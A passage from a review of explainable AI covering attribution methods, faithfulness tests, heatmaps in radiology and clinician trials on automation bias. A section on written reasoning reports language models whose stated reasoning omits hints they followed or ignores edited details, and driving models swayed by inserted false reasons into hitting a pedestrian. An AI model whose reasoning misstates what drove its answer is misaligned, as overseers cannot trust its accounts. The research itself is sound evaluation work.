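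An intrusion detector often summarises each network connection as a row of numbers, such as its duration, the amount of data sent and the number of failed logins. A model then estimates the probability of an attack. Suppose the average estimate is 4% and one connection gets 92%. SHAP might attribute 50 percentage points of the difference to failed logins, 30 to the number of recent connections from the same computer and 8 to the time of day. An analyst can look up the failed logins and decide whether to block the computer.

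LIME could score the same features, but it works from randomly altered copies of the connection record, so two analysts who open the same alert could see different reasons for it unless the software uses the same random numbers each time. Some of the copies may also describe impossible connections, such as one that sent a large file in zero seconds.

Both methods explain why the detector raised an alert, but not whether an attack took place. A backup program with an expired password could produce the same failed logins and the same SHAP scores as an attacker. This matters because most alerts are likely to be false. If 100 of a million connections are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless connections will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. A useful explanation must help the analyst dismiss false alarms quickly without dismissing real attacks.

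Explanations can also help attackers. Someone who learns that failed logins raise the score can spread the attempts over several days. A company therefore has a reason to restrict who sees the explanations, even though openness is a common argument for providing them.

In false data injection, a related threat to power grids, an attacker alters the measurements that operators rely on. Chowdhury and Li report that researchers have used explanation methods to make detectors of these attacks more transparent and to help locate the altered measurements. As with voltage disturbances, an explanation may wrongly identify an unaffected sensor as the source if its readings normally move with those of the compromised one.

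Wiggerthale and Reich found only one paper on drinking water, too few to identify a usual technique. The energy reviews cover forecasting and electricity networks, so their findings cannot be extended to reactor control or safety systems in nuclear plants.

### Tests on live and field data

Medical reviews count how many studies reached live use or tested on new patients. Reviews of power and transport infrastructure mostly describe such testing in general terms, so an exact comparison is impossible.

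| Field | Evidence from live or field tests |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 3 of 62 studies in Abbas and colleagues' review were pilot installations; 3 of 75 in Mazza and colleagues' review were prospective |
| Grid stability | No count; unstable cases are mostly simulated |
| Energy forecasting | No count; 23% of studies reported computing cost |
| Grid disturbances | No count; much of the evidence is from simulated, controlled or limited tests |
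| Transport infrastructure | No count; many studies were done in laboratories |

The missing counts do not prove that engineers test less often than doctors, because Hu and colleagues recorded whether each study took place in a laboratory, a simulation or the real world and could have published the figures. But Xie's *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* also finds that power system studies rely heavily on offline accuracy and a limited range of simulations.

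Grid companies cannot cause a blackout to test an explanation, but they could run a model silently alongside their existing simulations, much as COMPOSER was run in a silent hospital trial, and check whether the actions it suggests would work. Tests in network security could produce results sooner, because alerts arrive all day and analysts eventually find out what caused many of them. A company could show explanations with a random half of its alerts and compare how quickly and accurately analysts handle each half.

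## Tests of whether explanations match the model

A trial that compares analysts' work with and without explanations can show whether the explanations help, but not whether they are faithful to the model. Analysts might work faster even with explanations that misdescribe the detector. To test faithfulness, researchers have to compare the explanation with the model, which they usually do by computer, without users.

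In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 papers that proposed automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure faithfulness, and three partly do. Tests in the largest group, with 119 papers, compare explanations with a known right answer, often one that people have marked, such as the outline of a tumour. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparisons with human markings tend to measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a network recognises cancer from a label on the scan, a faithful heatmap will highlight the label and get a low score. Few of the tests have an agreed pass mark, so researchers mostly use them to compare methods with one another or with a random explanation.

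### Removing the top-ranked inputs

The second-largest group, with 75 papers, removes inputs in order of importance and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve. With $n$ inputs, and $p_k$ for the output after $k$ removals, it is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

and a smaller area is better.

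In the sepsis example, the risk was 60% with both readings abnormal, 30% with only lactate high, 20% with only blood pressure low and 10% with neither. Suppose the model also receives the patient's temperature but ignores it. Removing a reading here means replacing it with a normal value.

| Ranking in the explanation | Risk (%) after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure, temperature | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 21.7 |
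| Blood pressure, lactate, temperature | 60, 30, 10, 10 | 25.0 |
| Temperature, lactate, blood pressure | 60, 60, 20, 10 | 38.3 |
| Average of all six possible rankings | | 30.6 |

The explanation that puts temperature first does worse than a random ranking, as it should.

But the result of removing a reading depends on what the software puts in its place. If it replaces blood pressure with zero, the predicted risk might jump from 60% to 95%, because the model has learned that lower pressure means more danger and no patient in the training data had a pressure of zero. An explanation that correctly ranked blood pressure near the top would then look unfaithful. Removal can also understate an input's importance if another input carries the same information, because the output may barely change until both are removed.

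One remedy is to delete the top-ranked inputs from the training data and retrain the model, so that it is trained on data with the same gaps. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), Hooker and colleagues did this and found that many popular methods ranked inputs no better than chance. However, the retrained model may rely on different inputs, so this does not reliably test whether an explanation matches the original model.

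Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed how much it matters what replaces the removed parts of a medical image. They trained a transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. On 116 test scans, they removed patches in the order given by each heatmap. In one version they painted the patches black, and in another they made the network skip them, which introduces no unnatural pixels. The table gives the areas for some methods.

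| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order, probably because the black squares disrupted the network. When the network skipped the patches, all the methods beat the random order, two by a wide margin. Looking at the heatmaps would not have revealed this, since most of them highlighted the lesion in malignant cases. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a more accurate network.

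### Random weights and small changes

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on the model. An edge detector, for example, will outline the ribs and heart in any chest X-ray. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a test for this problem by Adebayo and colleagues. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the deepest, and recomputes the heatmap after each layer. Since the altered network has lost what it learned, its heatmap should no longer resemble the original. The usual measure of similarity is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two heatmaps rank the parts of the image in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

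*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which offers a checklist for researchers, advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method whose explanations barely change when the model's weights do. A method that passes this test may still produce wrong heatmaps, because the test shows only that they depend on the model in some way.

Another test repeats the explanation after a tiny change to the input. One version divides the change in the scores by the change in the output:

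$$s=\frac{\lVert\phi(x+\epsilon)-\phi(x)\rVert_2}{|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)|+\delta}$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of scores, $f$ is the model, $\epsilon$ is the change, and $\delta$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a repeat blood test moves the sepsis risk from 60% to 61%. If the scores for lactate and blood pressure go from 30 and 20 to 31 and 20, $s$ is about 1. If they go to 18 and 33, $s$ is about 18, and the doctor sees the main reason switch from lactate to blood pressure even though the patient has barely changed.

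Stability is desirable, but it does not show that an explanation is useful, because a method that gave every patient the same scores would be perfectly stable. Explanations can also change when the input does not. In an example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), SHAP lists different important inputs when it is run twice with different random numbers. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* adds that a method may be highly repeatable on one medical imaging network and less so on another. A hospital would therefore have to test the method on its own model.

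### Different explanations of the same case

Researchers often measure agreement between two methods by the overlap between the sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$, that each one ranks highest:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If each method picks ten words and they have five in common, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood smear images, found an average overlap of 0.58 between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which means that regions of equal size would share about 73% of their area. Some of the differences were large. In one image, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining flaw at the edge, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores widely.

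Agreement was lower for text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five explanation methods to a language model that classifies medical abstracts. The average overlap was 0.31 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.19 between SHAP and an attention-based method. In one example, no word appeared in all five explanations. The explanations were also less stable when the model was less confident, which is when a doctor most needs them. When no clinical term was dominant, they assigned some of the credit to minor grammatical words.

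Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. SHAP and the TREWS stars give different numbers for the same sepsis case because they measure different things. But a doctor normally sees only one explanation and cannot tell that another method would have pointed to different factors.

Differences between models' explanations are harder to interpret. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three networks made predictions about lung cancer images that correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. The networks may have used different parts of the images, but LIME's random sampling could also account for some of the difference. Running LIME twice on the same network would show how much.

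### Whether a heatmap reveals a mistake

Developers often present heatmaps as a safeguard, reasoning that a doctor will distrust a network that responds to the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the location of the highlighted areas can reveal errors. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was about one finding, such as a collapsed lung, on one X-ray. Depending on the network and the site, 47–66% of the positive findings were false alarms.

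The heatmaps passed the test with random weights. After Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer, the new Grad-CAM maps had an average correlation with the originals of 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. To measure how plausible each heatmap was, they calculated

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

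If 90% of the heat falls inside a chest that covers 60% of the image, $E$ is 1.5.

If the networks made mistakes because they relied on the wrong part of the image, $E$ should be lower for false alarms than for correct findings. At the training hospital, $E$ was no better than chance at telling the convolutional network's correct findings from its false alarms. It scored 0.48, where 0.5 is chance, while the network's confidence scored 0.65. In Hanoi, $E$ scored 0.62 and confidence 0.69. Adding $E$ to an error detector based on confidence made no meaningful difference at most sites, and it worsened the detector for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Findings with more heat inside the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital but more likely to be right in Hanoi.

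Confidence was also more useful than $E$ in practice. In Hanoi, keeping only the most confident half of the convolutional network's positive findings cut the share that were false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest $E$ cut it to 50%.

Chapagai and colleagues point out that for this kind of network, the heatmap is not independent evidence about the decision. The network averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells, multiplies the average by a weight $w_k$, and adds up the results:

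$$y=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=b+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The expression in the last brackets is, up to a constant factor, the Grad-CAM heatmap before the software sets negative values to zero. The heatmap divides the score $y$ among the regions of the image, so when the score is wrong, the heatmap shows how much each region contributed to the wrong score.

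$E$ is a crude measure, because all the heat could lie inside the chest but over the wrong lung, which a radiologist might notice. On X-rays where experts had outlined the finding, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the outline for at most 58% of findings, compared with 89% for points that radiologists chose.

Heatmaps may be even less reliable for models that answer questions about medical images in words. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared such models' heatmaps with areas marked by radiologists and with randomly placed boxes. It also covered 256 patches of each image, one at a time, to see which affected the answer. All of these models failed at least one check, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed them all.

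### Test scores and people's judgements

An explanation that does well on computational tests may still be confusing. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in what they substitute for a missing input, such as zero, the average or values drawn from other cases. The study recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Four of its five datasets concerned credit, income or fraud, and one concerned maternal health. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Some cases came without an explanation, but the screen layout stayed the same.

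Better scores on the standard measures were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. The version that substituted zero did best on the removal test, but the odds that people rated it clear were 43% below average. Those odds were 52% above average for a version that drew each missing input separately from the data. People were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few inputs, although designers often assume that such explanations are easier to follow. Several versions made people more confident, but none reliably made them more accurate.

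These results come from tables of mostly financial data with named inputs, and may not hold for heatmaps. Faithfulness tests are still useful because an explanation can be clear but false. To find out whether people understand an explanation, though, developers have to ask them.

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253. They judged 16 to be off topic and found that 128 had tested explanations with people and 109 had not. The 128 make up 0.7% of the original total.

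That figure is probably too low, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search would miss an abstract that mentioned a "user study" or an evaluation by radiologists, because neither matches its list of phrases. Reviews based on reading every paper found higher shares. Suh and colleagues cite one by Nauta and colleagues in which about a fifth of 300 papers included tests with users, and Kuznietsov and colleagues found user studies in seven of 80 driving papers. Even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many recruited students when the intended users were experts such as pilots or doctors.

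### Interpretable models instead of explanations

The weaknesses of post-hoc explanations are central to Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and that the user cannot tell which ones. When something goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot the explanation as well as the model.

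A readable model also makes it easier to combine a score with outside information. Rudin gives the example of a risk score used in American courts that does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and allow for it. Rudin also reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as this score does. Companies have little reason to develop such simple models, because it is hard to charge for them.

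Grad-CAM is a partial exception to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, because its heatmap can match the network's last step exactly. However, the heatmap does not show how the network produced the feature maps, and Rudin also objects to explanations that omit too much to be useful.

One reply is that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input scored 0.900, and a predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations scored 0.895. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and gives up little of what the interpretable model would have shown. But a predictor can match outcomes well without working the way the black box does, as in Rudin's example of race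 and rearrest. The same figures could also support Rudin, since the interpretable model scored only 0.017 lower than the black box and people can read it in full.

Interpretable models can also take more work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper about astronomy, argues that experts must build a lot of specialist knowledge into an interpretable model before it performs as well as a black box.

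The strongest objections to interpretable models come from image and driving tasks, where a short formula based on pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin argues that developers can still build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. The traffic sign classifier by Chaghazardi and colleagues shows that this can work for a narrow task, but nobody has an equally readable model for a whole street scene.

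This is a good reason to use a black box for such tasks, but it does not make the explanations more faithful. Where the data are tables of named measurements, as in most sepsis and power grid models, those who prefer a black box should have to justify using one.

### Whether written reasons drive the output

Many researchers treat the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer as an account of how it reached the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on such reasoning from 2024 and 2025. The central claims of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems depended on the written reasoning being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

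A common test adds a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C", and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint when the model follows it. Barez and colleagues report that explanations from two early-2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. They also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate the problem. An explanation may leave out one influence and still describe the rest of the model's reasoning correctly.

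*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions. The researchers changed a clinically important detail in each question, then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. In one question, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", but the model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

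Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5%, so keeping it was usually reasonable. However, the reasoning failed to account for a detail that a doctor would expect it to cover. Most of the models were small or old, and individual results ranged from 26% to 96%, so the average is a poor guide to current systems.

Results may be better on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues' models did just as well without written reasoning, so the questions probably did not require it. A model can also recall a familiar answer without working it out, which may help to explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers to clinical questions often had less faithful reasons than incorrect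 ones. Even long reasoning may contain few steps that matter. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Afolabi and colleagues in which only about 10% of the steps individually affected the answer.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's written reasons describe the car's path and how much they influence it. To measure influence, they changed the meaning of the reasons and recorded how far the planned path moved, beyond the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning. They expressed this as a percentage of the movement when the model's cameras were blanked out. The table shows the results for three models on the same set of real driving events.

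| Model | Path went to the stated side | Effect of changing the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes (89%) | 1–10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 2–15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 14–19% |

AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated direction, but changing the meaning of its reasons had little effect on the path. Deleting the text had a larger effect. Changes in meaning affected Alpamayo-1.5's path more, but its stated direction predicted that path no better than chance. The comparison may understate the match between stated direction and path, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. On a road that curves left, a car can move to the right within its lane and still end up on the left.

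*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that inserted reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5, even when they called for emergency braking or rapid acceleration. Manalu and colleagues found a moderate influence. In simulator tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a false statement that the road was clear made the same model hit a pedestrian. A developer therefore cannot assume from one set of scenes that a model's written reasons are harmless or informative.

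## Experiments with clinicians

An explanation can match the model closely and still not help the doctor who reads it. Researchers test whether it helps by asking clinicians to judge cases with and without it. For their review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations.

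Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 participants and a total of 861 across all 51. Ud Din and colleagues judged 31 to be at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These ratings add up to 52, so the reviewers probably counted one study twice. They rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, however good its design.

The table shows what they found for each outcome, counting only studies that measured it directly.

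| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the results in these rows are weaker than they look. A positive result for preference means only that clinicians had a clear favourite among several explanations. More trust is a benefit only when the AI is right. Many of the results for understanding come from clinicians' own ratings, and in a study of 27 ophthalmologists, the doctors often overestimated how much they had understood. In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers collected opinions or had a few specialists look over the explanations, without measuring whether anyone's decisions changed.

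The largest study in the review, by Mertes and colleagues, had 118 participants, none of whom were medical experts. They make up 14% of the review's participants, although the review was supposed to include only studies with clinicians.

The results in the row for decisions matter more to patients, and it is encouraging that 23 of the 34 were positive. But some of these studies compared doctors who had no AI with doctors who had both the AI's answer and an explanation. In those studies, any improvement could have come entirely from the answer.

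### Separating the advice from the explanation

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training. They asked each to read 25 MRI scans of brain tumours and decide whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For every scan, the surgeons gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, and finally saw a heatmap and could change their answer again.

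Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The total gain divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{88.5-82.5}_{\text{total: }6.0}=\underbrace{(87.7-82.5)}_{\text{advice: }5.2}+\underbrace{(88.5-87.7)}_{\text{heatmap: }0.8}$$

The heatmap's share was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). If heatmaps had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this null result elsewhere in their review but still cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect on decisions.

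Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods for producing the heatmap and used SmoothGrad, which had best matched the model in computational tests. The surgeons still complained that a coloured area gave them no reasons and described no clinical features, so it didn't help them tell when the AI was wrong.

The study could have missed a small benefit, though. Jin and colleagues based their sample size on the effect of the AI's answer, which was much larger. The surgeons had also committed to an answer twice before they saw the heatmap, which may have made them less willing to change it.

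Other studies with separate stages have mostly found the same pattern. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), the AI's answer improved clinicians' accuracy, but explanations did not significantly improve it further. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found a benefit from explanations. The table also includes an ultrasound experiment from *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025).

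| Study | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation added | p-value for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.35 |
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Not given | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Nicolson and colleagues: average error in fetal age | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 0.6 |

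Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. Of the 76 dermatologists in the 2025 melanoma study, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

Nicolson and colleagues looked more closely at these differences by having nine sonographers and one doctor estimate the age of a fetus from 65 images at each stage. The explanations matched parts of the new image with parts of images from the training data, so a clinician might see that the fetus resembled one of 30 weeks. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Explanations slightly increased the participants' confidence in their own estimates but not their trust in the model.

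It is harder to show that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation. Any extra material gives them another chance to think about the case, and even a meaningless chart might make an answer look more authoritative. Few experiments control for these effects, but *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a useful way to do so. The researchers shuffled the explanations in 10 cases, so that the scores no longer matched their features, and did not tell the doctors. If doctors do just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content is not helping them.

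### When the AI is wrong

Overall accuracy says little about safety, because most of the cases in these experiments are ones the AI gets right. If the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases, and clinicians who see its answer are right in a share $r$ of those cases and a share $s$ of the others, their accuracy is

$$A=q\,r+(1-q)\,s$$

When $q$ is high, a small rise in $r$ can outweigh a large fall in $s$. An explanation that makes doctors accept everything the AI suggests could therefore raise $A$ while removing the protection a second opinion is supposed to provide.

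The decisions that Jin and colleagues recorded show both effects. The table counts readings in which the surgeon was right.

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the heatmap added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 readings) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| AI wrong (89 readings) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

The AI's answer corrected 36 mistakes and caused eight new ones. After seeing the heatmap, which should have helped with those eight, surgeons were right in only one more of the 89 readings.

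An experiment without explanations shows how strong automation bias can be. As *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These figures do not carry over directly to hospital practice, because the product was simulated and the researchers decided how often it would be wrong.

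Some experiments on explanations include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. This means $q$ was 1 in the formula above, so anything that persuaded participants to agree with the advice counted as an improvement.

Only six of the 51 imaging studies directly tested safety. In one of them, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), 10 clinicians each judged 10 AI predictions about whether a COVID-19 patient needed to go to hospital. Five of the 10 predictions were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Only 50 of their 100 judgements were of correct predictions, so they must have accepted a wrong prediction in at least 36 of the other 50, or 72%. Ud Din and colleagues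 instead report the 86% as the clinicians' rate of agreement with the AI in cases deliberately chosen because it got them wrong.

Even 72% is worrying, but the explanations may not be the cause. Every clinician saw explanations for every case, so their decisions can't be compared with decisions made without them. The wrong predictions also came after the five correct ones, and two clinicians who thought aloud during the test suggested that these later cases were harder. If a patient was borderline, agreeing with the AI might have been reasonable even though the hospital had done something different.

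*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), another of the six studies, found that more explanation could lower accuracy. It tested 28 clinicians on breast images, using a model that was 81% accurate. With only the model's diagnosis, the clinicians were right about 74% of the time. Adding the probability of each diagnosis made almost no difference, but adding the location of the tumour lowered accuracy by 7 points, to about 66%. A fourth version, which also showed how confident the model was about the location, gave a similar result and was harder to understand. Clinicians still did better with any of the four versions than with no AI.

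Ud Din and colleagues rate this study as low risk of bias, which seems generous. Every clinician went through the versions in the same order, from least to most explanation, so tiredness or a harder set of images could have caused some of the drop. The tumour outline came from a second network, so it may not show what the first network relied on for its diagnosis. The study is good evidence that extra information does not always help, but it does not show that explanations in general make doctors less accurate.

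A companion paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), suggests one way extra information can do harm. High confidence scores made clinicians trust the AI more and rely on it too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious.

The remaining four safety studies come from other groups. Cabitza and colleagues ran two of them, testing designs meant to make doctors think harder. Natali and colleagues tested coloured heatmaps with orthopaedists, and Gallée and colleagues tested explanations based on named attributes and typical examples.

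| Study | Clinicians | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues (2024) | 16 | Similar past cases | Positive |
| Cabitza and colleagues (2025) | 10 | Evidence for and against a diagnosis | Positive |
| Natali and colleagues | 16 | Coloured heatmaps | No effect |
| Gallée and colleagues | 6 | Attributes and typical examples | Mixed: more confidence whether the AI was right or wrong |
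| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 | SHAP, a decision tree and a readable model | Negative |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 | Probabilities and tumour location | Negative |

These six studies had only 86 participants in total, and the designs of the two with negative results make it hard to attribute those results to the explanations. The share of studies with positive results, two out of six, is therefore not a useful estimate of how often explanations make AI safer.

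### A randomised test with biased models

Larger experiments outside the review give a clearer answer for heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They used each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing failure. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heatmaps with the AI's ratings and the rest to see the ratings alone.

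Each participant saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which should have warned a doctor that something was wrong. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed from that baseline.

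| | AI's rating alone | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models. This difference was not significant, and the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. A moderate benefit is possible, but the heatmaps clearly did not undo the damage, even though they are supposed to reveal this kind of error.

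Ud Din and colleagues describe two further experiments with similar results. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms and found that heatmaps, with or without numerical scores, did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this study out of their main results because people had designed the explanations by hand. The test was therefore fairly generous to the explanations, which did not have the faults that software can introduce. Nagendran and colleagues tracked doctors' eye movements and found that the doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

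Heatmaps may also make clinicians less certain without helping them recognise when the AI is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), student and qualified radiographers were more likely to be unsure of a diagnosis after seeing a heatmap. Wrong AI feedback still lowered accuracy, by 9.6% among the students and 4.3% among the qualified radiographers.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, describes a study in which clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But the review also lists it among three studies in which clinicians showed over-reliance or a related bias.

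Training seems to protect clinicians more reliably than heatmaps do. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced readers did worst when given wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) similarly found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower at the higher level of training, in a randomised simulation with 20 trainee radiologists. Bergomi and colleagues instead found that more experienced clinicians agreed with the AI more often, but they had only 10 participants. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms for which Dratsch and colleagues gave them bad advice.

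### Designs that did better

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations had the most consistently positive results. These explanations show a similar past case, or an altered version of the image that would have changed the model's answer. They suggest that comparing cases forces doctors to reason actively, whereas doctors can look at a heatmap passively. This is plausible, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports.

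In their view, the strongest study is by Mertes and colleagues, who calculated in advance how many participants they needed and randomly assigned them to see altered images, LIME heatmaps or another kind of heatmap. The altered images did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the 118 participants were non-experts, who had no years of experience with real X-rays to compare the altered ones against. A radiologist might notice that a generated image was anatomically odd, or might find the change too obvious to be useful.

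The two studies by Cabitza and colleagues used clinicians. In one, the system showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, it presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and doctors became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. Both designs address the main problem with ordinary explanations, which is that they support only the answer the AI has already given. But the studies had 16 and 10 participants and come from the same research group, so another group needs to repeat them with many more doctors.

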